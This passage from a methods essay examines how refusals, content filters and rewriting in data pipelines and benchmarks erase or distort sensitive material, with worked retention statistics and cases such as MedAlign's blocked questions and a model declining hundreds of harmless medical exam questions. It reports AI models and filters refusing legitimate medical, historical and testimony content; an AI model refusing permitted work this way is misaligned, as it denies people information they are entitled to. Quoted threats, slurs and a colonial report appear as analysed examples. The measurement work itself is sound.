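- A threat to stab a Muslim family "one by one" became a wish to "intervene harshly", and the rewrite no longer mentions their religion.
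- A claim that Jews are in charge, worded with a slur, became "the Jews have taken control". The slur is gone, but the conspiracy theory remains.

The first rewrite loses the victims' identity and the threatened act, while the second keeps the harmful claim.

Shao and colleagues also counted how often trained models used words from a list of 50 that were typical of the original posts. The list contains slurs, but also "jews", "gay", "black" and "white", so a model that stopped mentioning Jewish or gay people would look less toxic by this measure.

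They acknowledge that the method can weaken tone, sarcasm and emotional intensity, and that they did no systematic human evaluation. They tested it only on short hateful posts, so its effect on historical documents is unknown.

An operator can test a similarity score before using it by swapping the killers and the victims in 50 passages and scoring the altered versions against the originals. If the altered versions score about as high as good rewrites, the score can't detect a change in who did what.

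### The case for rewriting

Developers rewrite text mainly to avoid deleting it. *Detoxifying the Commons* notes that deletion tends to remove text by or about marginalised groups, and that public-domain text is already scarce. Rewriting can also preserve facts, as Jiang and colleagues showed when their models still answered questions about public company executives after private details were removed.

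Deletion can also fail as a safety measure. Maini and colleagues further trained their models on harmless maths problems, then tested them with harmful requests. The model trained on unfiltered pages gave harmful answers 38.8% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the one trained on only the safest pages. Adding rewrites brought the latter figure down to 33.6%. Shao and colleagues found that training GPT2-XL on rewritten posts cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 54% to 18%. PleIAs had no comparable evidence when it released its tools and left gathering it to future work.

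*LLM in the Loop* (2025) built a dataset of hate speech and its harmless paraphrases, and removed texts that the language model would not rephrase. The paper also concludes that some toxic texts have no harmless version with the same meaning.

Rewriting is easiest to justify when readers need the information but not the original wording, as with health advice on an abusive forum. It is much harder to justify for a historical source, where the wording is part of the evidence. PleIAs's own rule also allows a third option, which is to add a warning and keep the original text.

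### One sentence, four treatments

Suppose a colonial newspaper from 1896 contains the invented sentence in the last row below.

| Treatment | Text in the dataset | What a model could learn about the period |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | None | Nothing from this report |
| Softened | "In March, officials settled a tax dispute at Adeko, where several residents lost their lives." | That people died in a dispute, with nobody responsible, and that colonial newspapers described colonised people neutrally |
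| Annotated | The original, after a note: "This report approves of a punitive attack and calls its victims savages." | Who attacked whom and why, how the newspaper described the victims, and why that description is objectionable |
| Kept | "On 4 March Captain Harrow's column burned Adeko for refusing the hut tax and shot eleven savages." | The same facts and the newspaper's attitude, without any criticism of it |

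One sentence would hardly affect a model, but a pipeline makes the same kind of change to thousands. When a passage is deleted, the model learns from whatever other accounts survive. Softening adds false evidence that competes with those accounts, so it can be worse than deletion for questions about the period.

Keeping the sentence unchanged is also risky, because a model may learn to call people savages. Annotation reduces that risk only if the model connects the note with the text, which an operator would need to test. A careful rewrite could also work: "A colonial newspaper reported in 1896 that Captain Harrow's column had burned Adeko over unpaid hut tax and shot eleven people, whom it called savages." This version attributes the insult to the newspaper and keeps every fact except the day and month.

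### A before-and-after check

To check a rewrite, a reader or a language model first lists the original's claims, the people who acted, the people they harmed, the dates and places, and any quoted words. Published rewrites have made errors in each of these categories. A second reader, or a separate call to the model, makes the same list from the rewrite without seeing the first list. The operator then marks each item as kept, changed, missing or added.

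| Element | Question | Failure in a published rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Does the rewrite assert the same thing? | "Disposing of" Black politicians became "addressing the concerns of" Black leaders |
| People who acted | Can a reader tell who did it? | White Southerners became "wealthy landowners" |
| People harmed | Can a reader tell whom it was done to? | A threatened Muslim family lost its religion |
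| Dates and places | Do they survive? | The printed opening of the Duluth rewrite gives neither |
| Quoted words | Are the words in quotation marks still the original ones? | "Pure cussedness" became "pure laziness" |

The generator's own list of edits is a useful place to start, but the Langston article shows that such a list can omit the most important edit. A person should also read a random sample from each subject.

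Results are most useful when reported separately for each element. If 190 of 200 war passages keep their dates but only 120 still identify who acted, the prompt is probably causing blame to be removed, and the operator can instruct the generator to name whoever the source names. A passage that fails on claims, people who acted or people harmed should be rewritten again. If it keeps failing, an annotated original is usually better for a history corpus.

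The operator should keep each original under an identifier shared with its rewrite, and restrict access to the original if it is dangerous or private. The record should list the dates of the original and the rewrite in separate fields, along with the model and prompt that produced the rewrite.

People who choose the data can see a label in the metadata, but training code often reads only the text field. The text itself should therefore begin with a line such as "Modern adaptation, written by a language model in 2026, of a newspaper report from 1896."

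## Measuring what was lost from inside the pipeline

An operator who still has the seeds and the logs can follow every item through the pipeline and add up the losses from refusals, blocked requests and filters for each subject. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write a list of subjects before looking at any results.
2. Label every seed with its subject before generation starts.
3. Record what happens to each seed at each step.
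4. For each subject, divide what came out by what went in.
5. Read a random sample of the removed items.

The list of subjects comes first because someone who starts from the removed text will pick subjects that stand out in it, and in a large set of removed texts some subject always stands out by chance. An operator can add a subject later, but should report it separately and confirm it on a new batch. The subject label belongs on the seed because a rewrite may change the words a classifier relies on. If a rewrite replaced "massacre" with "losses", for example, the classifier would no longer put the text in the war category.

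### Recording what happened to each item

Some developers already publish losses by step. *Agent-R²* (2026) describes a pipeline that builds office tasks from real documents. The pipeline discarded about 2,200 of its 10,000 seed documents when a model looked for a workflow in them, and about 3,800 more when it searched for matching attachments and checked them. These counts show which step discarded the most documents, but not whether the 6,000 discarded documents dealt with different work from the 4,000 it kept.

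An item can break several rules, so the log needs a convention for which rule to record. *Secondhand Stress* (2026), a study of Reddit forums about graduate admissions, applied four rules in a fixed order and assigned each lost record to the first rule that removed it. The losses then add up to the difference between the 1,587,512 records at the start and the 1,302,394 at the end. But a late rule's count depends on what the earlier rules have already removed. A guard model that runs after a word list may have a small count even though it would have removed most of the same text on its own. To measure this overlap, the operator can run every filter on a random sample of the input and store all the verdicts.

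Software defaults can leave some losses unrecorded. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's framework for building synthetic datasets. The framework keeps the failed checks and scores for each record that a check rejects. If a request fails permanently, however, the framework drops the whole row and records the error in an optional trace. An operator who leaves tracing off may therefore know why each rejected passage failed but have no record of the blocked ones. Storing each document's filter score is also optional in a related NVIDIA tool, according to its guide, *Classifier and Heuristic Quality Filtering*.

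The size of the finished dataset is a poor measure of what a filter removed, because other text may have replaced it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a keyword filter that flagged 9.30% of its pretraining data for discussing AI, then replaced those documents with others drawn at random from the text that had passed. If the originals are kept, researchers can count the losses later. The French government's *compar:IA* (2026), a collection of conversations with language models, drops every conversation that seems to contain personal data, about 5% of the total. Researchers can apply for access to the raw version, so they could still work out which subjects lost the most conversations.

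Partial refusals are the hardest outcome to record. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators sorted 500 replies, with 97% agreement on full refusals but only 49% on partial ones. It makes sense to have two people read suspected partial refusals and to report the disputed ones separately.

### Retention and relative retention

A subject's retention rate is the number of its items that came out of the pipeline divided by the number that went in. Its relative retention is that rate divided by the rate for everything else.

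Suppose a pipeline starts with 10,000 seeds, of which 200 concern wartime sexual violence. The generator refuses 30% of these and 1% of the rest. The guard model then removes 25% of the remaining passages on the subject and 2% of the others.

| | Wartime sexual violence | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Generator refusals | 60 | 98 | 158 |
| Guard model removals | 35 | 194 | 229 |
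| Remaining | 105 | 9,508 | 9,613 |
| Retention rate | 52.5% | 97.0% | 96.1% |

The pipeline loses under 4% of its seeds overall, but the subject's share of the data falls from 2.0% to about 1.1%. The pipeline keeps 52.5% of seeds on the subject and 97.0% of all others, a relative retention of about 0.54. The subject accounts for about a quarter of the losses (95 of 387), so the removed text is a good place to look for such gaps.

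The same calculation works for each step. Relative retention is 0.71 (0.70 ÷ 0.99) at the generator and 0.77 (0.75 ÷ 0.98) at the guard model, and the two multiply to 0.54. Replacing the guard model with one that treats all subjects alike would therefore raise the subject's relative retention only to 0.71.

An operator who can't follow individual items may still be able to label samples from before and after the filter. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) uses a classifier to chart each topic's share of a web corpus before and after filtering. Converting such shares to odds gives relative retention. The odds of the subject against everything else go from 200:9,800 to 105:9,508, so its relative retention is 0.54. Refilling the dataset at random from the retained text leaves the shares, and therefore this result, roughly unchanged. But the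 classifier has to work equally well on both samples, which is doubtful if the pipeline has rewritten the text in between.

### How labelling errors hide a loss

Few operators can label millions of seeds by hand, so they usually use a model, whose mistakes matter most for rare subjects. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are wrong.

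In the worked example, suppose the labeller finds 90% of the 200 seeds on sexual violence and wrongly adds 1% of the other 9,800. The set labelled as sexual violence then contains 180 correct seeds and 98 wrong ones. Because the wrong ones pass through the pipeline at the ordinary rate, these errors make the gap look smaller, raising the measured retention rate from 53% to 68% and relative retention from 0.54 to 0.70.

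Pinterest's team describes a standard correction, named after the statisticians Rogan and Gladen:

true share = (measured share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suppose the labeller has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it finds 90% of true cases, and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Before filtering, the measured share is 2.78%, which corrects to (2.78 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1), or 2.0%. After filtering, the measured share is 1.97%, which corrects to 1.09%. The correction requires the labeller's error rates to be the same before and after filtering, and the operator has to measure them on a random sample of this data.

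That condition fails if the labeller misses the same texts that the pipeline loses. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), language models labelling Bengali social media tended to fall back on answers such as "No" or "Other". They missed 79.9% of the items that people had marked as hateful, although there were only 46 such items. Such a labeller might file the most graphic accounts of sexual violence under "everything else". If the generator then refused those accounts, the measured retention rate for sexual violence would still look high.

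Adding more models as labellers helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared them with the majority of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of k models, the panel is worth

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine models and a φ of 0.39, that comes to about 2.2.

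People should therefore check a sample of labels for each subject. *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026), a collection of online discussion about social groups, checked a separate sample for each kind of group. Of 700 comments, 3.3% were irrelevant if one rater's approval was enough to keep a comment, and 6.1% if both raters had to approve. Some groups needed more rounds of cleaning than others to reach the target, which a pooled sample could have hidden. These samples reveal only wrongly included items. To find missed ones, someone also has to read seeds that the labeller put under "everything else".

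### Three kinds of missing data

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that made data go missing. His answer led to a classification that statisticians still use. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains the classification with a weighing scale, and each category has a counterpart in a pipeline.

| Kind | What the chance of loss depends on | Weighing scale | Pipeline |
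|---|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the item | The battery runs out | A crash destroys a randomly chosen batch |
| Missing at random | Only things the analyst has recorded | The scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and someone noted the surface | Long passages time out more often, and the log gives their length |
| Missing not at random | Something unrecorded, possibly the missing value itself | The scale fails more often for heavy objects | The generator refuses the most graphic passages, and nobody recorded how graphic they were |

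The middle name is confusing, because such data is random only within groups that the analyst can identify.

Safety filters select text by its content, so their losses are almost never completely random. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran an experiment with edited social media posts and dropped every refused case from the analysis. Since the models refused some posts for hateful or offensive language, the remaining posts were probably somewhat milder than the original set. There were few refusals, so the effect was probably small. An operator whose generator refuses 30% of requests on a subject can't assume that the effect is small.

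Whether the loss counts as missing at random depends partly on what the operator records. To someone who downloads only the finished dataset, the lost passages are missing not at random. An operator with the seeds can record how graphic each passage is, when its author wrote it and whether it is testimony, then compare lost and kept passages that match on these traits.

A filter with a fixed threshold normally either always passes a given text or always rejects it, so each text's chance of passing is either one or zero. The more precisely the operator describes the lost passages, the more likely it is that no kept passage fits the description.

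### When weighting corrects the share

A common statistical remedy is to weight each remaining item by the inverse of its group's retention rate. *Assessing quality of life in a randomized clinical trial* describes the result as a "pseudo-population" in which nothing is missing. In the worked example, each of the 105 remaining passages on the subject gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.525, or 1.90, and each of the other 9,508 gets a weight of 1.03. The weighted totals are 200 and 9,800, so the subject's share returns to 2.0%.

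This restores the subject's share whenever some passages remain, but it restores the subject's content only if those passages resemble the lost ones. Suppose the 200 seeds were 120 court reports and 80 first-person testimonies, and the pipeline kept 96 reports but only 9 testimonies.

| | Court reports | First-person testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 120 | 80 |
| Remaining | 96 | 9 |
| Weighted total, one weight for the subject | 183 | 17 |
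| Weighted total, separate weights | 120 | 80 |

With a single weight, the subject's overall share is correct, but testimony falls from 40% of the subject to under 9%. Separate weights correct both shares. This is expected from *Survival analysis under imperfect record linkage using historic census data*, in which weighting removes the bias if the data is missing at random within the recorded groups.

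But each of the nine testimonies now counts almost nine times. The effective sample size (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights) falls from 105 to about 46. Training with these weights would repeat the same nine testimonies, and the model would learn nothing about the places and events that only the other 71 described.

If no testimony had remained, the weight would be 1 ÷ 0, and weighting could not help. Weighting requires every kind of text to have some chance of being kept, a condition statisticians call positivity. *Accounting for Missing Data in Public Health Research* describes the usual ways around a violation as changing the question or extrapolating from a model. An operator who has the seeds can do better by recovering the lost text.

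Retention close to zero is nearly as bad as zero retention. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* used weighting to estimate how many patients tested for respiratory viruses would have had abnormal results on other tests that doctors ordered for only some of them. For one heart test, 626 cases had an estimated chance of being tested below 1%, and only three of them had a result. Capping the most extreme weights lowered the estimated rate of abnormal results from 10.9% to 8.5%, so the estimate depends too much on the cap to be reliable.

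When the remaining passages may differ from the lost ones, the operator can still work out how wrong an estimate based on them could be. Suppose 52 of the 105 remaining passages name a perpetrator. If none of the 95 lost passages did, the original share was 26%, and if all of them did, it was 74%. Reading a random sample of the lost passages narrows that range quickly.

### How many items to read

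If a reader checks n randomly drawn items from a pile and finds no wrongly removed testimony, they can be 95% confident that such testimony makes up less than about 3/n of the pile. The limit is 5% for 60 items, 1% for 300 and 0.1% for 3,000. If the true share is p, the chance of finding none in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is roughly 3/n. The rule holds only for random samples, so it doesn't apply to the first 300 entries in the log.

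If the reader does find some, the 95% margin of error for a share p of n items is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a share near one half, 100 items give a margin of about 10 percentage points and 400 items about 5. In the worked example, 105 out of 200 is an exact count for that run, but as an estimate of what the pipeline would do to similar text in future, it has a 95% interval of 46% to 59%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in retention from 97% to 90%, the operator needs about 190 seeds on the subject and as many on other subjects.

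These figures are calculated as if the passages were independent, but passages from the same book tend to pass or fail together. The formula for the panel of models also applies here. If the 200 seeds came from five memoirs, with 40 passages each and a correlation of 0.1 between passages from the same memoir, they would carry as much information as 200 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.1), or about 41, independent passages. The interval would then run from roughly 37% to 68%. Adding books is usually better than adding passages from the same ones.

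With a simple random sample, reviewers also mostly read about common subjects. Only about 20 of every 1,000 seeds in the example concern sexual violence. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) had this problem when it checked a keyword detector for refusals, because some models rarely refused. It sampled 504 replies, balanced by model, topic and the detector's result, and hid the other scores from the people who read them. An operator can balance a sample by subject and pipeline step in the same way, but has to weight each group by its real size before giving an overall figure.

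When a large set of items has no labels, a classifier's scores can guide which ones to sample. Pinterest's system gives items with higher risk scores a better chance of selection, then divides each sampled item's contribution by that chance to keep the estimate unbiased. This raised the share of relevant items in its samples by 6 to 11 times. Adding a small constant to every score keeps low-scoring items eligible for selection, which matters if the classifier doesn't recognise older language. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, moderate use of the scores narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. An extreme setting made it 2.9 times as wide as the moderate one, because a few items had most of the weight in the estimate.

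Testing many subjects produces false alarms. Among 40 subjects with no real difference in retention, about two will fall outside a 95% range by chance. Stranisci and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the reported findings.

### Planted documents and matched pairs

A more direct test is to add documents whose subjects are already known, so that labelling errors can't affect the result, and count how many come out of the pipeline. The operator might add 100 published accounts of wartime sexual violence and 100 accounts of farming or travel that are similar in age and length. If 40 of the first group and 95 of the second come out, relative retention is 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or 0.42.

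Planted documents also test whether the removal log is complete, because every one that disappears should have an entry. Each document needs an identifier in its metadata, since a generator may drop any marker in the text. The operator should take the planted documents out before training. Real documents work better than invented ones, because a model asked to write test passages may soften them. It also helps to plant a few passages that the filter ought to remove, so that anyone who loosens the filter can see whether it now lets them through.

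This method shows that a subject is losing text but not what triggers the loss. To find the trigger, the operator can test pairs of passages that differ in a single term. Suppose 200 passages each exist in two versions, one using "raped" and the other the older word "violated". The pipeline treats both versions alike in 150 pairs, removes only the "raped" version in 44 and removes only the "violated" version in 6. If the wording made no difference, the 50 unequal pairs would split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 44 to 6 would occur by chance less than once in a million tries. Using "raped" instead of "violated" raises the removal rate by (44 − 6) ÷ 200, or 19 percentage points.

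Swapping the names of groups, such as "women" and "men", can make a passage historically false or odd, so someone should read the altered versions first.

In a full pipeline, a step that removes duplicates may delete one version of each pair, so the two versions should go through in separate runs with identical settings. A generator can also refuse a passage once and accept it the next time. Sending one version through twice shows how often that happens, and a difference between the two versions matters only if it is clearly larger than the difference between those repeat runs.

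### Why the overlap of two filters can mislead

An operator with a pile of discarded text, no labels and little time for reading may be tempted to search the pile with two classifiers and use their overlap to estimate what both missed. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains how biologists estimate animal populations this way. They catch and tag n₁ animals, release them, later catch n₂ and count how many of those, n₁₂, have tags. The population is then about n₁ × n₂ ÷ n₁₂. Researchers have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in software.

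Suppose one filter finds 60 accounts of sexual violence in the pile, another finds 50, and 30 appear in both sets. The estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 30, or 100 accounts. Together the filters found 80 different accounts, so they seem to have missed about 20.

The formula assumes that finding an account with one filter doesn't change the chance of finding it with the other. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) notes that this is hard to verify from the data. Suppose the pile really holds 200 accounts: 100 in plain modern language and 100 in old euphemisms, such as "dishonoured". If developers trained both filters on modern text, both may miss all the accounts that use euphemisms. The counts would still be 60, 50 and 30, and the estimate would still be 100, even though the filters had missed 120 accounts. Developers couldn't detect this error from the three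 counts alone.

Models often share mistakes. All nine models in Kohli's panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Models with different designs can also share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 items that a specialised decision model had got wrong with high confidence. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. Guard models from different companies also agree with one another, and with a crude word list, well above chance.

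Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested overlap estimates in a case where the true number was known. The experiment replayed the work of AI agents, about 316 to 353 actions per run, while two logs lost records in the same outages. An estimate from those two logs had a 95% interval that contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, and it was too low by 54 actions on average. With a third record of a different kind, the final state of the system, the interval was right in 269 runs. (Theodoro had set aside another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting them as failures gives 269 of 300.)

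The third record also has to miss things for different reasons. In a separate simulation, Theodoro raised the loss rate by a fifth for actions that the final state didn't show. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, and it was barely wider than before.

For discarded text, the best record of a different kind comes from a person reading a random sample, but that sample gives an estimate without the overlap formula. An overlap estimate is therefore most useful as a rough minimum, and only if the two filters tend to miss the same things. If each filter finds what the other misses, for example because one works best in English and the other in French, the estimate will be too high.

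### Who should draw up the subject list

If the subject categories are too broad, a gap can be hard to see. Suppose the 200 seeds on sexual violence are part of a "history" category with 1,000 seeds, and the other 800 pass at the ordinary rate. The history category then keeps 88% of its seeds, a relative retention of 0.91. An operator might reasonably ignore that figure, even though nearly half the seeds on sexual violence were lost. Categories such as "Finance & Business" and "Food & Dining", which the Romanian study used, are much too broad for this purpose.

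Lists also depend on which resources are easy to get. Stranisci and colleagues took gender identities and countries from Wikidata, but left out religion, social class and political belief because they lacked ready word lists for them. Seven of the 17 world regions on their list had fewer than 50 sentences each, so the main analysis excluded them. An audit can therefore miss a subject because it is already rare, though reporting it as "too few to measure" at least records the omission.

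The people who built the pipeline shouldn't draw up the list alone, since they may have overlooked the same subjects when they chose the seeds and filters. Historians and other specialists can name events and older terms that engineers don't know. Stranisci and colleagues recommend consulting members of affected groups about how training data represents them. These people may also know which accounts matter and which words their communities use. The filter's written harm categories are another good source, because each one is close to legitimate material, such as testimony about sexual violence or medical writing about drugs. The list should also include some harmless subjects that are equally rare, so the operator can tell a safety filter's effect from the general loss of uncommon text.

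Comparing word frequencies in the removed and kept text can reveal losses without a list of subjects. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Follow the Gradient*, using a filter they built to remove training examples that weaken a model's safety. They compared words and word pairs within one part of the dataset at a time, so that differences between the parts couldn't distort the result. In a set of maths problems, the comparison pointed to Python error messages, which few people would have put on a list of subjects. The filter removed examples containing them at 1.71 times the set's average rate. But in many parts of the dataset no clear pattern emerged, and Reddy and colleagues call their findings suggestive. An operator who finds an unexpected word this way can add it to the list and measure its retention in the next batch.

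None of these methods can detect a subject that never became a seed, because its retention rate would be zero divided by zero. To find one, the operator has to compare the seeds with a source outside the pipeline, such as a library catalogue or the index of a reference work on the war.

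## Checking whether the test data has the same gaps

A model that knows little about a subject can still score well if the test leaves out the same subject. This can happen when a developer builds the training set and the test with similar generators and filters, because the test then loses the same material as the training set, including the questions that would reveal the gap.

Suppose a history test should have 1,000 questions, 50 of them about massacres, but the generator refuses to write 45 of those 50. Two models taking the test both answer 90% of the ordinary questions correctly, but one learned from filtered text and can answer only 20% of the questions about massacres.

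| | Trained on unfiltered text | Trained on filtered text |
|---|---|---|
| Score on all 1,000 questions | 90.0% | 86.5% |
| Score on the 955 questions in the finished test | 90.0% | 89.6% |

The full test shows a difference of 3.5 points, while the finished test shows 0.4 points, which most people would attribute to chance.

Quality scores can also look normal when much of the material is missing. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers had models label themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. The models refused 44% of requests on average, most often for graphic content. But the refusal rate barely correlated with the study's two quality measures (below 0.2 in either direction), so those scores could not be used to detect the missing testimony.

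### What test makers leave out

Some test makers report how much they removed. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) reports filtering out "26% of queries marked as not safe for work", which probably means that about a quarter of all queries were marked and removed. The *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (2025) describes using GPT-4 to choose passages from which to generate queries for a test of search engines. Errors and malformed replies eliminated 8.9% of the passages, but that figure doesn't show how many of these failures, if any, were refusals.

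*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tests factual knowledge with 1,500 questions and excludes "unsafe" ones, along with ambiguous questions and those whose answers change over time. These exclusions are reasonable for many purposes, but the test can't measure what a model knows about the excluded subjects.

A small overall loss can remove whole topics. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety test, excluded 128 of 3,355 prompts (3.8%) because a model checking their meaning returned no verdict. The test's main set contains 245 harmful requests, each in nine versions. The model returned no verdict on 117 of these versions, and 90 of the 117 came from ten requests that received no verdict on any version.

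Dropping incomplete items can also remove good answers. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026), content filters declined 26 of 1,400 requests, all with Norwegian prompts. To keep the comparison between languages balanced, the researchers dropped every version of an affected question for the model concerned, which removed 52 responses, half of which the filters had allowed.

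### MedAlign's blocked questions

*MEDALIGN* (Fleming, Lozano and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 303 questions and instructions that clinicians had written for an AI assistant. Each came with a patient's record, and clinicians judged the answers. Three of the six set-ups used GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure service, whose content filter blocked 44 of the 303 in at least one of those three set-ups.

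The questions themselves could be harmless. One asked whether a patient had ever taken a statin, a common cholesterol drug. Fleming and colleagues suspect that the filter reacted to descriptions of anatomy in the records. Their example is a note on an infant's breastfeeding difficulties that said "she pushes out the nipple with her tongue".

They first scored blocked questions as incorrect, then rescored every model on the 259 questions that were not blocked for any GPT-4 version. The last column below is calculated from their percentages.

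| Model and the text it could read at once | Correct, all 303 | Correct, remaining 259 | Correct among the 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, whole record in pieces | 65.0% | 68.3% | 20 |
| GPT-4, 32,000 tokens | 60.1% | 69.9% | 1 |
| GPT-4, 2,000 tokens | 51.8% | 52.5% | 21 |
| Vicuña-13B, 2,000 tokens | 35.0% | 35.9% | 13 |
| Vicuña-7B, 2,000 tokens | 33.3% | 34.4% | 12 |
| MPT-7B-Instruct, 2,000 tokens | 31.7% | 30.5% | 17 |

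Removing the 44 questions put a different model in first place. The 32,000-token version sent a long stretch of the record in one request, so a single passage could cause the filter to block the whole answer. The version that read the record in pieces could keep its earlier answer when the filter blocked one piece. The measured benefit of reading 32,000 tokens instead of 2,000 also rose from 8.3 to 17.4 points, though the paper's abstract gives only the smaller figure.

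The blocked questions don't seem to have been much harder than the rest. The three open models, which didn't run behind Azure's filter, answered 32% of the blocked questions correctly, compared with 34% of the other questions.

Long requests still cause this problem. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that one paragraph of ordinary encyclopedia text could make a provider reject a 126,000-token request without indicating which paragraph was responsible. The researchers found the triggers by repeatedly splitting the text in half, which took 105 calls for one provider. That provider's filter was inconsistent, so they treated a piece as safe only after it had passed three times in a row.

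### How much the missing answers could matter

If a model answers c of a test's n questions correctly and leaves m unanswered, its score on the full test must lie between c/n and (c + m)/n. For simplicity, suppose that GPT-4 with 32,000 tokens answered none of the 44. It got 181 of the other 259 right.

| Assumption about the 44 missing answers | Correct out of 303 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None would have been right | 181 | 59.7% |
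| 21 would have been right, as for the 2,000-token version | 202 | 66.7% |
| The same share would have been right as for the other 259 | 212 | 70.0% |
| All would have been right | 225 | 74.3% |

An evaluator who drops the 44 questions without saying so would report 69.9%, which would look like a score for the whole test. It is one only if the third assumption holds, and that is doubtful because the filter selects questions by content, not at random. Scoring every blocked question as wrong also gives a single number, but it measures the filter and the model together.

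The 32,000-token version's range, 59.7% to 74.3%, includes the 65.0% scored by the version that read the record in pieces, so the results don't show which of the two is better. But the 32,000-token version beats the 2,000-token one on this test whatever the missing answers would have been, because the 2,000-token version would have scored 59.4% even if it had got all 44 right. These bounds don't include sampling error, which adds about five points in each direction for a test of this size.

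For a single subject, the range can be much wider. If the filter blocks 12 of 20 questions on infant feeding and the model gets six of the other eight right, its accuracy on all 20 could be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

### What has changed since 2023

According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, all customers can now choose the severity at which each filter blocks text, but they need approval to turn filters partly or fully off. An operator could set a more permissive threshold before testing a model on medical records. The filter might still block a note about breastfeeding, depending on how the classifier rates it. In an April 2026 thread on Microsoft's support site, people were still discussing harmless text that the filters had blocked.

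Blocking can also be much worse on newer models. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model. It declined 222 of the 1,273 questions in MedQA, a test in the style of US medical licensing exams. Its accuracy was 79.7% when the declined questions were counted as wrong and 96.6% when they were excluded. GPT-5 and two older Claude models declined almost nothing and scored between 94.3% and 96.0%.

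Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 matches or beats the other models on the questions it answers. But they compare its score on those 1,051 questions with the others' scores on all 1,273. A fair comparison would score every model on the same 1,051. Their data do show that difficulty doesn't explain most of the points Fable 5 lost, because all three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions it declined or got wrong.

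Questions from the first stage of the exam, which covers basic science, made up 92.3% of the questions Fable 5 declined but only 45.1% of those it answered. On RareBench, a test of rare disease diagnosis, Fable 5 declined 1,115 of 1,122 cases. The bounds on its accuracy run from under 1% to over 99%, so the test gives almost no information about Fable 5's diagnostic ability.

Evaluators still disagree about how to score a block. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) asked models whether posts were harmful and counted a blocked post as a "yes", so a block could count as a correct answer. MedAlign's first analysis would have counted it as an error. In *EnigmaForge*, Eisner (2026) tested models on logic puzzles hidden in stories and reported blocked puzzles separately. The filter on Claude Fable 5.1 blocked 585 of 600 attempts, but the model did well on the 14 it answered.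 Eisner therefore treats the model's overall score as a lower bound and warns that a benchmark that scores refusals as failures partly measures filters.

### Judges that overlook what is missing

Many tests use a language model to grade answers, and such judges can miss omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using clinical notes like those AI tools draft from recorded consultations. They listed the facts in each transcript and corrected a note to match the list. They then made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. The main test had 293 copies with an omission, 202 with an added or altered statement, and 112 correct notes.

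Fox and colleagues tried eight judge designs, which varied in whether the prompt covered completeness as well as accuracy, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it judged once or eight times. They measured how often a judge rated a flawed copy below the correct note, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%. The designs scored 79% to 94% when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Two of the designs showed the same pattern with a judge from another model family.

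In normal use, a judge sees only one version of a note. The best score-based design flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the correct ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Rewording the prompt and optimising it with software did not produce a usable detector either. Fox and colleagues argue that an omission, unlike a false statement, leaves the judge no text to check.

Their remedy looks for omissions by checking the note for specific facts. One model call lists the facts in the transcript without access to the note, a second removes weak items and grades the rest by importance, and a third checks whether the note contains each fact. Flagging every note that lacked a critical fact caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. A single long prompt that followed a similar procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

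Even the better method missed nearly two thirds of the flawed notes. Both methods almost always missed notes that still stated the removed fact elsewhere, though those notes had also lost less information.

How the evaluator combines the checks also matters. On average, correct notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The gap is small because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes a note's average. In a smaller test, flagging notes that missed any critical fact caught 2.7 times as many flawed notes as flagging those whose average fell below a cut-off, with the same rate of false alarms.

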